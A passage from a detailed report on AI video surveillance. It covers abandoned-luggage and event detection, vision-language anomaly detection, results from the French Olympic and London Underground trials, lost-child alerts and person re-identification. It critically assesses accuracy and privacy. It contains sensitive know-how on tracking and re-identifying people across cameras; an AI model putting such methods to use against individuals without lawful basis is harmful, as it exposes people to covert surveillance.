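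Ghimire and Lee compared a method that uses one background image with a method that uses two, testing both on videos of illegally parked cars (*Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image*, 2025, a manuscript that dates from 2012). On street images of 658 × 329 pixels, the single-background method ran at 23 frames a second and the two-background method at eight. They found the two-background method more stable when the light changed or something briefly blocked the view, but they give no error rates and their videos are private.

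Their design also deals with objects that disappear into the background. Once a car has stopped for long enough, the program saves a picture of that patch of street, which gives the system a lasting record that a motion filter cannot provide. The program compares this picture with the current image about twice a second, and a similarity of 0.90 or more means that the car is still there. If there is too much movement around the car, the program postpones the comparison, so a passing lorry does not count as the car's departure. The same method works for luggage.

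Background subtraction remains useful on a cheap processor and can find objects that a detector has no class for, but it cannot identify who left them.

### Linking the bag to its owner

Current systems usually start from an object detector and a tracker, which supply labelled boxes and temporary numbers. The rule for abandonment then needs three more steps:

1. Choose an owner for each bag, usually the person who carried it or the nearest tracked person when the bag first stands alone.
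2. Start a timer when the distance between the two on the floor exceeds the limit.
3. Reset the timer if the owner returns, or raise an alert if it runs out.

The first step, linking the object to its owner, is the most likely to fail. Smith and colleagues describe what tends to happen when a person puts down a suitcase. At first, a single tracking box covers both. When the person walks off, the old box may follow the person while a new one appears around the suitcase, or it may stay with the suitcase while the person gets the new one. A program that always takes the older box to be the owner will sometimes treat the suitcase as its own owner.

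Their tracker did not distinguish people from luggage, so they searched its output for things that were small, slow and long-lasting. In the first PETS sequence, this search picked out both the backpack and its owner, who had stood still for a while before putting it down. Modern detectors label people directly and avoid much of this confusion, but the French software of 2024 still sometimes reported seated or motionless people as objects.

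Tracks also broke off or swapped ID numbers. Since abandoned luggage does not move, Smith and colleagues avoided this problem for the bag by making a template of its outline and searching the same spot throughout the video. This showed when the bag arrived and whether it was still there. They still had to rely on the tracker for the owner, who moves.

### When a stranger stands by the bag

In this invented timeline, the rule sets a distance limit of three metres and a time limit of two minutes. One system records which track belongs to the owner, and its timer stops only when that person returns. The other does not identify an owner, so anybody near the suitcase resets its timer.

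| Time | What happens | Timer with an owner | Timer without an owner |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 08:42:00 | Track 31 sets down the suitcase | 0 s | 0 s |
| 08:42:10 | Track 31 is more than 3 m away | Starts | Starts |
| 08:43:30 | Track 58, a stranger, stops beside the suitcase | 80 s | Resets to 0 s |
| 08:44:10 | The stranger is still there | 120 s: alert | 0 s |
| 08:44:50 | The stranger leaves | Already alerted | Starts again |
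| 08:46:50 | Nobody is near | Already alerted | 120 s: alert |

The second alert comes 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the first, and one stranger caused the whole delay. In a busy hall it can be far longer. Suppose people pass within three metres at random, at an average rate of λ a minute, and each one resets a timer of *T* minutes. The average wait for an alert is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{\lambda}$$

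If every passer-by resets a two-minute timer, and people pass at random at an average rate of one a minute, the software takes an average of 6.4 minutes to decide that an object has been abandoned. At three people a minute, it takes more than two hours. An installer can set the timer to ignore people who walk past, but a stranger who stops to read the departure board still resets it.

PETS 2006 included this problem. In one sequence, the owner leaves while a second actor stays close to the suitcase. In another, five people move close to it after the owner has gone.

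During the French trials, which analysed the video on servers rather than in the cameras, the software was not allowed to identify people. According to the Comité d'évaluation, this meant that it could not distinguish between people who stood near an object one after another, so it missed an object whose owner had left if somebody else came close. It mostly detected luggage correctly when the surrounding area was completely empty, which is rare in a station or outside a stadium. About two thirds of SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects were false, though furniture and puddles caused many of those errors.

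The privacy limit's effect on detection depends on how a system applies it. A track number doesn't identify anyone, and while both tracks remain unbroken, software can distinguish the owner from the stranger without computing a face template or comparing clothes. If the owner walks behind a pillar or out of view, however, whoever next approaches the suitcase gets a new number, say 73, and the software cannot determine whether 73 is the owner coming back or a second stranger. It may miss an abandoned bag if it assumes 73 is the owner, or raise a false alert if it assumes 73 is a stranger and the owner has in fact returned. Comparing appearance would often settle the question, but that is re-identification, which a strict rule against recognising people excludes.

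An operator can reasonably accept this loss, particularly in a quiet corridor where strangers seldom stop. The EU-funded SUBITO project took the opposite approach. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the project set out to detect abandoned baggage, identify the person who left it, and determine that person's location or route. To produce that route on demand, a system must be able to follow any traveller with luggage through the station.

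### Other events from the same parts

Most configured events need only the same few ingredients: a zone, a direction, a length of time and a count.

| Event | A typical rule | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A person's feet are inside a closed polygon | Perspective can place someone in the wrong zone |
| Loitering | One track stays in a polygon for more than 60 seconds | A broken track restarts the clock |
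| Wrong-way movement | A track moves against the permitted direction | One step back may be enough |
| Crowd density | The number of people per square metre exceeds a limit | People hide one another |
| Illegal parking | A vehicle stands in a no-parking zone for more than 60 seconds | A traffic jam can meet the same conditions |

Intrusion is the simplest rule because the software doesn't have to identify an owner and often doesn't need a timer. But it does have to check where the person's feet are. When someone stands at the edge of a platform, their head and torso can overlap the track in the flat image even though their feet are safely on the platform. A rule that tests the whole box around the person will then raise a false alert. The French operators reduced such errors by redrawing their zones, sometimes after several attempts.

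For wrong-way movement, let **u** be an arrow of length one in the permitted direction and **d** the person's movement over the last few seconds. The rule applies when

$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u} < -m$$

where *m* is the distance that a person may move backwards without causing an alert. A small *m* catches people early, but it also catches those who step aside or turn to look for a friend. At an Olympic venue, committee members saw a single step in the wrong direction trigger an alert.

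To measure crowd density, the software divides a count of people by an area instead of tracking individuals. French operators often set it to alert only when there were more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, which is very crowded. False alerts are rare with a limit that high, partly because all alerts are rare, so an absence of alerts is little evidence of whether the software can count.

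Even a simple intrusion rule depends mostly on the detector's ability to tell people from animals. In the Home Office test of a zone between two security fences, any person in the zone should trigger an alarm. The actors walk, crawl, drag themselves along the ground and roll like logs, and the same footage contains foxes, rabbits, squirrels and insects on the lens.

A fall is harder to detect because positions and times do not define it. Software can check whether the box it draws around a person suddenly changes from tall to wide, but bending down to a suitcase or lying down for a rest produces much the same change. The Paris police found that their software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size, and did not use fall detection in live operation. In Cannes, the software reported a pavement as a fallen person.

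Fights raise the same difficulty with two people. Two tracks that meet and move quickly could be two people fighting or two friends hugging. The software has to analyse limbs and movement over several seconds, and it needs training examples of real fights, which are scarce and varied. Patrikar and Parate (2021) note in *Anomaly Detection using Edge Computing in Video Surveillance System* that classifiers trained on defined classes of event reliably recognise only those classes.

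Weapons are also hard to detect because they are small. If a person 1.7 metres tall spans 170 pixels, a pistol 20 centimetres long spans about 20, even when nothing hides it. During the Cannes film festival, the software missed some weapons that police officers carried close to the body and raised false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. By the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected soldiers' rifles but still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns.

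### What the older benchmarks measured

Smith and colleagues solved six of the seven PETS 2006 scenarios using only one of the four camera views, which was a creditable result. But the seven sequences last less than 14 minutes in total, and only six contain an abandoned item. The organisers supplied no training videos, so the researchers chose some settings by hand with knowledge of the test data. Such a test can show that a method copes with a difficult scene, but not how many false alerts it would raise per day.

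The Home Office used much more video, about 24 hours in each abandoned-baggage dataset, and kept one dataset private so that manufacturers could not tune their products to it. It combined precision *p* and recall *r* in a single score:

$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,r\,p}{r+\alpha p}$$

The weight α depends on the software's job. For live baggage alerts, the Home Office set it to 0.35, which makes precision count for more, because each false alert interrupts an operator. For software that only decides what to record, it used 35, which makes the score almost the same as recall. The hypothetical station software described earlier, with 90% recall and 15% precision, scores 0.19 for live alerts and 0.79 for recording, so the same product can be close to useless for alerting an operator but quite good at marking recordings for later. The Home Office did not publish the score needed for approval.

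### Events described in words

Researchers now mostly test a broader task, video anomaly detection, in which software scores every frame for how unusual or threatening it is. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 uses vision-language models without training them on examples of the anomalies. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen frame of an anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal frame, so guessing gives 50%.

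*NOVA*, by Yin, Kao and colleagues (2026), compares each frame with written descriptions of normal and abnormal scenes and with the opening frames of the same video. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)*, by Dawoud and Khan (2026), scores individual frames with little computation and runs a more computationally intensive analysis of a longer passage only when the first score justifies it. The system processed 41 to 49 frames a second, more than twice the rate of the best earlier method of its kind.

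| Method | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NOVA | 89.86% | 95.07% | | |
| SAAF | | 92.07% | 86.70% | 80.54% |

These are strong results for systems not trained on the task, but none of them measures precision. A threshold that flagged just 1% of normal footage would still produce over 14 minutes of false alarms a day on every camera. The results also come from datasets of other events. UCF-Crime's 13 classes include robbery, fighting and arson, but not abandoned luggage.

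Vision-language models could let an operator type a description of an event instead of waiting for a manufacturer to add a function. *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes the user's text as the definition of the event and queries a vision-language model about the video, with no retraining. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) examines a two-step version, in which one model describes the clip and a separate text classifier matches the description to a label.

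Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, asked whether systems that accept written definitions of an anomaly detect the particular event described or just anything unusual, which they call definition blindness. Ordinary tests hardly reveal this problem, because nearly all the frames that a system should reject are normal ones. On UCF-Crime, one such system, LaGoVAD, scored 80.8% when the requested events were compared with normal frames, but 49.9%, about the same as guessing, when they were compared with other kinds of anomaly. Because normal frames made up 96.4% of the comparisons, the combined score was still 79.7%. On XD-Violence, a branch of LaGoVAD that never received the definition scored 84.7%, against 85.9% for the full system.

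Song and Lee therefore removed the normal frames and tested whether each system ranked the requested event above other anomalies:

| System | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LaGoVAD | 45.2% | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 64.9% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| DeCoS | 76.1% | 87.1% | 78.3% |

The general vision-language models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 did better than the specialised LaGoVAD. DeCoS, Song and Lee's own method, scores a description against competing ones and subtracts what they have in common, so a scene that looks vaguely violent under every description does not get a higher score. Because the method needs these competing descriptions, setting it up takes a little more work than typing one sentence.

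The general models lost their advantage on 43 real videos that each contained at least two kinds of event. Supplying the right description instead of a wrong one lowered InternVL3's score by 2.6 points and Qwen3-VL's by 6.1, while raising DeCoS's by 36.1. The sample is small, but operators would use these systems on real footage. An operator who asks for shootings might not mind getting alerts for every explosion and brawl, but the extra alerts are a more serious problem when the law permits looking only for the requested event.

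These methods may be particularly bad at detecting abandonment. A picture of a suitcase whose owner left three minutes ago can look exactly like a picture of one whose owner is standing just outside the frame. Yin and colleagues deliberately describe normality as static scenes with little movement, which suits a robbery detector but also matches a suitcase alone on a floor. They also use a video's opening frames as the normal reference, so a bag that was already there would look normal. A written description could replace the detector's fixed list of classes, so an operator could ask for a cello case or a gas cylinder. The system would still need a track to establish who brought the object and a timer to measure how long that person had been away.

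## How event detection performed in French and London trials

Two public deployments give some idea of how many alerts a working station would produce and how many would deserve a look, which benchmarks built on staged suitcases cannot show. Around the 2024 Olympics, the Paris police, two French transport operators and the town of Cannes tried event detection on about 800 cameras. London's transport authority ran it for a year in one Underground station. Only the London trial used an edge device. The French operators analysed their video on servers, so their results are evidence about the software rather than about edge computing. The same software would make the same errors, such as mistaking a puddle for a bag, on an edge device.

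### The French set-up

A French law of May 2023 allowed the trial until 31 March 2025. The trial was limited to eight types of event and to protecting large sporting, recreational or cultural gatherings. The interior ministry chose the software for all participants after the national metrology laboratory had tested five products on specially made footage. Three companies won contracts, but one company's contract covered regions where nobody took part. Wintics supplied the police and both transport operators, and Videtics supplied Cannes, so nearly all the results concern the Wintics product.

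The Comité d'évaluation had an independent chair and a panel of members of parliament and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties. A second panel represented the services that used the software. Committee members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games, but the operators supplied the alert counts, and each applied its own criteria.

The equipment differed a good deal. SNCF's 11,000 fixed cameras in stations around Paris feed a data centre over optical fibre, and SNCF analysed up to 300 streams at a time. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, also analysed up to 300, using three servers on an isolated network. During the Olympics it rotated among 830 cameras. Cannes came closest to an edge installation, with 17 cameras and a single server, which was in the town's video centre and had no outside connection. The Paris police used up to about 190 cameras in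 a single test. Some of their cameras were temporary, could be fixed to a roof or balcony, and sent video over 4G.

The 4G link could not always carry enough frames per second for the detector to work properly. At the Stade de France, where the mobile network was saturated, the police placed cameras further away and used spare optical fibre instead. A detector inside the camera would not have needed a steady video link, which is an argument for edge processing, although the trial did not test it.

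Each alert listed the camera, the time and the type of event but did not mark the person or object that triggered it, so the operator had to search the picture. SNCF preferred this because it wanted staff to judge the scene without prompting from the software, whereas RATP would have liked a marker. SNCF's operators could also check neighbouring cameras. At RATP, staff in a separate room checked each alert first and passed the plausible ones to the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone.

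### What SNCF's 270 abandoned objects were

SNCF gave the most detailed account of its errors. During the Olympics, its software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects:

| What the software had found | Alerts |
|---|---:|
| Station furniture | 94 |
| A reflection, a puddle or a trick of the light | 35 |
| Other errors | 39 |
| **All false alerts** | **168** |
| Cleaning or maintenance items | 81 |
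| Objects that SNCF judged relevant | 21 |
| **All technically correct alerts** | **102** |

Precision was 38% (102 out of 270) counting every object that really stood alone, and 8% (21 out of 270) counting only those worth checking. The first figure is fairer to the software, which had not been trained to ignore objects not worth checking, such as buckets. The second better reflects the operator's experience, which was to look at about 13 scenes to find one that mattered.

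Some of the errors at the Gare du Nord came from new furniture brought in for the Games and puddles left by heavy rain. RATP did worse, with 42 correct alerts out of 193 (22%). At the Cannes film festival, the software raised no useful alerts for abandoned objects. The Paris police did not try this function because they saw little use for it on the street.

The software mistook some seated or motionless people, including homeless people, for objects, which the committee considered the most serious kind of error. An operator who looks at the picture will correct the mistake, but a person who sits in one place all day may keep attracting attention that other travellers do not. The committee found no discriminatory use of the system, but warned that an operator could misuse it to target homeless people in this way.

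Many of these errors look fixable. The law did not allow anyone to collect footage from the trial to retrain the software, so it kept making the same mistakes. If a second check, perhaps by a vision-language model, had removed the false alerts caused by furniture, lighting effects and cleaning equipment without losing any relevant object, SNCF would have had 60 alerts, of which 21 (35%) were relevant. That is a hypothetical best case, but a person can recognise most of the errors it removes from a single picture.

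### Better results for intrusion and crowding

The software did much better when it only had to find people in a forbidden zone or estimate crowd density. Precision in this table is the share of alerts that the operator counted as technically correct.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNCF, 56 days | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
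| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong-way movement | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |

SNCF also stated that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but its other figures allow at most 78%. Even if all 660 correct intrusion alerts from the 56 days had come during the Olympics, adding the 102 objects and five crowds would give only 767 correct alerts.

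Few correct alerts were important. Many of the "intruders" were maintenance workers or other staff who were allowed to be there. Of RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, its operators passed only 14 to the security control room: 11 intrusions, two objects and one crowd. RATP's 14 and SNCF's 21 are not comparable, because SNCF used a less strict test and judged only whether an object was of a kind worth checking.

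Performance depended as much on conditions as on the type of event. Low cameras in well-lit corridors gave excellent results for intrusion. At the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, moving branches, animals and insects caused many false alerts. Operators had set up some cameras in fine weather and had to switch them off temporarily when it rained at the start of the Games. The software was also clearly less effective at night, when most people trespass on railway tracks.

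The fire detection software mistook vehicle lights, flashing beacons, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise and sunset for flames. The committee judged the results for fires and fallen people very unsatisfactory.

### How the settings flattered the figures

The French operators chose settings that limited the number of alerts, to avoid constantly interrupting control-room staff. These settings make the successes hard to interpret.

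RATP set the software to report a crowd movement only if people were moving very fast. It received no such alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded two. These numbers are too small to show whether the software can recognise a crowd movement. SNCF's precision of 100% for crowd density during the Olympics is based on five alerts. If only 55% of the software's alerts were correct on average, all five would still be correct in about one in 20 sets of five alerts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

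Cannes had no such limits during its 13-day film festival, and 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, an average of one every 30 seconds, day and night. Each shift had a single police officer to deal with them. The officers processed 25,639 alerts and never needed to send a colleague to the scene. For later events, the town raised the threshold, chose its cameras more carefully and worked more closely with the supplier. Officers then found the system much more bearable, although the alerts still contained many errors.

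SNCF received 1,552 alerts over 56 days, or about 28 a day, and needed no extra staff to handle them. This light load probably explains why its operators tolerated a low precision that would be unworkable on a larger scale. If all 11,000 cameras in the region produced alerts at the same rate as the 300 in the trial, SNCF would have about 1,000 a day to check.

### Nobody knows how much the software missed

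All these figures measure precision, and almost no one collected the data needed to calculate recall. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for checks on samples of video, but operators made them only occasionally, citing a lack of time and staff.

The software gave SNCF 102 correct alerts for objects. If its recall was 90%, it missed 11 others, but if its recall was 30%, it missed 238, a difference large enough to change the verdict on its performance. There is reason to suspect misses, because the rule for detecting abandoned bags failed whenever another person stood near the bag.

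SNCF checked its control room's incident reports against the cameras and events in the trial, and found no incident that the software should have caught but missed. This is some evidence that the software missed little, but a bag that neither staff nor software noticed would leave no incident report. The result also depends on what counts as a miss. When crowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF concluded that none of the cameras set up to measure density was positioned to detect it. The software was therefore not at fault, but an operator relying on the system would still have had no warning.

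At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols that had entered a monitored zone. The police checked whether it had missed any other patrols only after the committee asked, and found that it had missed none. Detecting both patrols is a good result, but the sample is tiny, and the check shows that the police could easily have collected more data.

The committee wanted operators to stage events by leaving a bag, simulating a fire or walking into a closed zone. RATP did not stage a crowd movement with its own staff in a closed station because it was unsure whether the law allowed it. This was an unfortunate effect of a strict law, since a staged test with volunteers is about the least intrusive way to measure recall.

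Tests of this kind can overturn a favourable evaluation. The Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection* includes a contribution by Lequesne, a committee member, on the American company Evolv. Evolv sells scanners, not camera software, to detect weapons at entrances. Official evaluations had been positive, but later incidents and further tests showed that the scanners could not detect knives.

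### What came of the alerts

Very few alerts led anyone to act at the scene. SNCF sent staff seven times during the trial, six times for intruders and once for an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord, where it set up a cordon and called a dog team. The Paris police recorded one intervention, at Vaires-sur-Marne. Cannes sent officers once, to a Christmas funfair, where the weapon on camera was a blunt katana won at a stall. RATP claims 62 interventions, but the committee describes these as cases sent to the control room for a further check, a few of which led to staff going to the scene.

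Some of the seven SNCF cases were serious. In one, an alert led an operator to spot a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was prepared to crawl under a locomotive, and the police later made an arrest. One such case may be worth many false alerts. But by January 2025, the interior ministry had committed about €886,000 to the contracts, including about €238,000 for SNCF. That is about €34,000 for each of SNCF's seven interventions, excluding staff time.

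The Olympics were a poor test of the software's usefulness, because police, soldiers and volunteers were everywhere. At one stadium, the police put a camera in front of a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The software was most useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large area that had no permanent patrol but had officers on bicycles close enough to respond. SNCF chose not to use the software in stations where nobody could have reached the scene in time.

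Operators mostly liked the system. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue, and one said that false alerts did not bother him because he could always see why they had occurred. Opinions on detecting abandoned objects were more mixed. SNCF has a strong reason to persist with it, since it sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 objects a year. It has 20 minutes to investigate each object, and an early alert improves the chance that the owner is still in the station. RATP's staff were also enthusiastic, but a police operator was less so, calling the technology "perhaps the future, not the present".

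The evaluation committee concluded that the trial did not support a general judgement on the value of AI in video surveillance, and left the decision to politicians. In April 2024, before the Games, a report for the French Senate's law committee had called for an exhaustive assessment before any decision to make the system permanent. The evaluators' caution seems fair for the trial as a whole, but the case for continuing is much stronger for intrusion on railway tracks than for abandoned objects, and very weak for fires and falls. The results also come from 2024 software that could not learn from its mistakes, so they are a poor guide to what a newer product could do.

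Evidence from other European countries is thinner. The Ministère de l'Intérieur lists a pilot in Mannheim since 2018, a three-month trial on a square in Hamburg and systems in more than 60 Spanish railway stations by January 2023, but gives no error rates. Lequesne cites a Belgian civil liberties group that said the Brussels police received many false alarms and could not respond to every alarm. She also cites press reports of success near Antwerp in analysing recorded rather than live video. Software there reportedly took 3.5 hours to review footage of illegal dumping that would have taken an officer 70 hours.

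### An edge device at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested a true edge system at Willesden Green, a busy station with few staff, from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 connected 24 analogue cameras, about 20 years old, to a computer in the station with two graphics processors. The computer analysed the video on site and sent alerts and still images with blurred faces to a data centre elsewhere in the UK, where TfL kept the images for 14 days and the alert data for four years. Supervisors saw the alerts on a tablet or desktop screen.

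TfL began with 77 possible uses and settled on 11 groups of events, with these results:

| Event | Alerts |
|---|---:|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Access to a closed area | over 7,000 |
| Person with a pram | 4,276 |
| Person beyond the yellow line for over 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Person on a bench for over 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycle or e-scooter | 644 |
| Passenger unable to get through the gates or use the stairs | 127 |
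| Unattended item | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchair | 59 |
| Weapon | 6 |

TfL's alert counts are hard to use as evidence of accuracy because they include its own simulations. For example, a police officer carried a machete and a handgun through the station at night. TfL reported no real weapons, so the six weapon alerts presumably came from such tests. TfL calls the results for unattended items promising, but it does not separate real bags from staged ones or correct alerts from false ones, so its 76 alerts cannot be compared with SNCF's 270.

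The system raised over 44,000 alerts in total. TfL counts 19,000 as alerts for supervisors, about 55 a day, and 25,000 as alerts the system acknowledged automatically. These categories are not quite consistent, since alerts for fare evasion and prams, which TfL collected only for analysis, total more than 30,000.

Supervisors acknowledged over 60% of their alerts and, according to TfL's slides, marked only 1% as invalid. That 1% is not a reliable false-alert rate. Under an agreement with the trade unions, staff used the system voluntarily, and they responded less in the later months. Some answered hours or days late, until TfL had the system close any alert after an hour. One per cent of 19,000 alerts is 190, but the trigger for bicycles and e-scooters alone produced 644, and TfL switched it off because so many were false. The software could not tell a child's scooter from an electric one.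 Staff may have ignored the false alerts or chosen the third option, "valid (no action required)".

Accurate alerts could be just as annoying as false ones. The litter detector correctly found newspapers and paper cups, but staff asked TfL to disable it. One platform gate produced an alert every time a driver walked through after emptying a train. Aggression was too hard to detect with the available training data, so TfL used raised arms instead, partly so that staff who could not reach a radio could signal for help. According to the Ministère de l'Intérieur, passengers who merely lifted an arm set off this alert several times.

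More than 300 alerts led supervisors to make an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line. TfL also reports that staff responded to alerts by going to help people who had fallen and to deal with people in closed areas or on the track, but it gives no count of these cases.

Unlike most of the French operators, TfL looked for events that the software had missed. Its team staged incidents and reviewed recordings. The team also retrained the software using fare evaders it had overlooked, after which alerts increased greatly. But TfL did not publish the share of events that the software missed. Tests with staged incidents would have overstated recall, because staff had trained the software on incidents staged in the same station with the same cameras.

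### When the edge device failed

Running the equipment in the station also caused problems. A test of the fire panel cut the power, which reset a network switch, and TfL discovered that nobody had installed the planned backup supply. On another occasion, staff noticed after a few days that expected alerts were not appearing. One of the two graphics processors had failed, and the supplier had to send a new device. The system later went offline for several days, and engineers visited many times before they found that the SIM card in the router had used up its data allowance, even though the design's main attraction is that it sends little data.

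In September 2022, shortly before the launch, the dashboard failed daily for several weeks. The encoder that passed the cameras' images to the edge device was sending them in bursts, and about 4 million frames arrived in ten minutes. TfL gives the expected number as 330,000 for 24 cameras at 25 frames a second, but the correct figure is

$$24 \times 25 \times 600 = 360{,}000$$

The printed figure would be right for 22 cameras. Either way, the device received more than 11 times as many frames as it should have. Its memory filled up, and it processed no frames until it recovered.

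Such faults can also cause missed events. TfL responded with reports showing whether each camera was online and how many frames the system was processing. An operator with a hundred stations would need this monitoring from the start, and engineers who could reach every site.

### From blurred faces to repeat offenders

TfL had promised at the outset to blur all faces and not to use face recognition. It recorded fare evasion only as statistics and, by agreement with the unions, did not send these alerts to station staff, who might have faced violence if they intervened. The software found more than 300 cases on some days. It also flagged parents who went through the gates with their children, until TfL set it to ignore anyone shorter than the gate.

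After six months, TfL extended the trial and changed its purpose. It stopped blurring the faces of suspected fare evaders, gave each incident a reference number and allowed inspectors to link incidents involving the same person. It could now keep the images of repeat offenders for longer than 14 days. TfL also discussed sharing pictures of the most frequent offenders with the British Transport Police to find out who they were and where they lived.

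Staff linked alerts involving the same person manually. A member of staff who recognised a repeat offender filed a report. An inspector then looked for matching alerts, asked the colleague to confirm the pictures, linked them and worked out when the person usually travelled, so that inspectors could wait at the station at that time. This is re-identification in the full sense, even though no software compared faces. The automatic alerts made it practical because inspectors did not have to search through hours of video.

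Staff filed only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against anybody, and the trial ended. The technical change had been easy, since the same cameras and edge device that produced anonymous statistics in the first half of the trial could support prosecutions in the second. TfL updated its data protection assessment to allow this, but the privacy team's comment in it still describes the risks to individuals as low because of "blurring of images and human decision-making".

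## Finding a lost child

When a parent reports a lost child, software can start from a photograph or description and link images of the child across hundreds of cameras. Staff at Willesden Green did similar work by hand when they linked pictures of the same fare evader. "Lost child" also refers to an alert that software raises when a small child seems to be alone, before anyone has made a report.

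### Alerts for a child who seems to be alone

To raise this alert, the software has to determine that someone is a small child and that no adult is with them. Height is the easiest clue to use, and TfL's system used it in a similar way to ignore anyone shorter than the ticket gate. In a calibrated camera view, the software can calculate height from the positions of the head and feet. When a trolley hides an adult's legs, however, the software gets the position of the feet wrong and may classify the adult as a child.

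Software can also estimate age from the face. To protect children's privacy, Yuan, Nikouei and colleagues (2020) classified faces as child or adult with 92.1% accuracy in *Minor Privacy Protection Through Real-time Video Processing at the Edge*. If the error rate were the same for both groups, then in a crowd of 950 adults and 50 children, the software would correctly label 46 children and mislabel 75 adults as children.

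*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (Nowak, 2026) describes a newer system, which ran for 17 days on a farm in Zimbabwe to test whether cameras could detect children at a workplace. One Jetson AGX Thor board on the site processed video from six cameras. On 58 hand-labelled items, precision was 64% and recall was 83%. A stricter setting raised precision to 90% but lowered recall to 60%. These figures exclude children whose faces the software never found, and there were probably many. One well-placed camera captured a face for 35% to 39% of the people it tracked, while the other five did so for at most 1.9%.

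The software had the most trouble with the youngest children. A local childcare organisation's register listed four aged six or under, and the software never estimated an age below seven from any of their faces. When it had only the body to work from, it usually returned an age of 22.4, the average in its training data. This is a serious weakness for a lost-child alert, because small children are the least able to ask for help or phone a parent.

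Nowak's system did not check whether children were alone, which is harder still. Flagging any child with no adult within three metres hardly works in a crowd, because a lost child surrounded by strangers looks accompanied. If adults stand at random with one to every ten square metres, a circle of that radius contains 2.8 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−2.8), or about 6%. The software has to track which adult arrived with the child, as it does with the owner of a suitcase, but the child and the adult both move, and it can lose track of either. Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete alert with staged lost children in a real crowd.

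### Searching from a parent's report

Suppose a six-year-old in a yellow raincoat disappears at a festival. Her father gives the control room a description and a photograph he took that morning, and the operator can search in three ways.

The simplest way to search video for a lost child is by description. *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Video using Height, Color and Gender* (2018) describes a method that selects people of the right height, compares the colours of their clothes, and uses gender only if several people still match. Alternatively, the software can turn a full-length picture of the child into a body embedding, which captures clothing and build and also works from behind. A face embedding, explained in a later section, does not depend on clothing but needs a clear view of the face.

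In an edge design, the central server sends the query to every node. Each node compares it with the embeddings of people who have recently passed its cameras, usually by cosine similarity:

$$s(q,g)=\frac{q\cdot g}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the query and *g* is a stored embedding, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Each node returns its best matches with a picture, time and camera number. The server merges them into one ranked list, and the operator rejects matches that show other children. The map then shows the latest confirmed sighting. If it is ten minutes old and the girl walks at one metre a second, she could be 600 metres away, so the operator may search again using the new picture. It resembles the other cameras' images more closely than the father's photograph does.

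### How good is the ranked list?

Researchers mostly use two measures, which Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, defines. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Average precision also takes account of the other correct pictures. If the cameras hold *K* pictures of the girl, then

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{N}P(k)\,m_k$$

where *N* is the length of the list, *P(k)* is the precision among the first *k* results, and *mₖ* is 1 if result *k* is correct and 0 otherwise. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all searches.

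Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of the girl. A search that ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th has an average precision of (1 + 2/4 + 3/10)/3, or 60%. One that ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 4th scores 64%, although its top result is wrong. An operator who wants any sighting would prefer the first list, while one who wants to reconstruct her route would prefer the second. Neither average precision nor the accuracy of the top result gives extra weight to the latest sighting, which matters most here. Both measures also apply only when the right person is in the gallery. If no camera has seen the girl, the software will still rank someone first unless it rejects matches that score below a threshold.

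On the standard benchmark, Market-1501, the system in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reaches 96.5% rank-1 accuracy and 92.5% mAP. Results fall when people change clothes. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, trained networks on pictures of the same person in very different outfits, alongside strangers who look similar:

| Dataset | Test | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PRCC | Same clothes | 100.0% | 99.4% |
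| PRCC | Changed clothes | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| LTCC | General | 93.8% | 67.7% |
| LTCC | Changed clothes | 60.2% | 34.4% |

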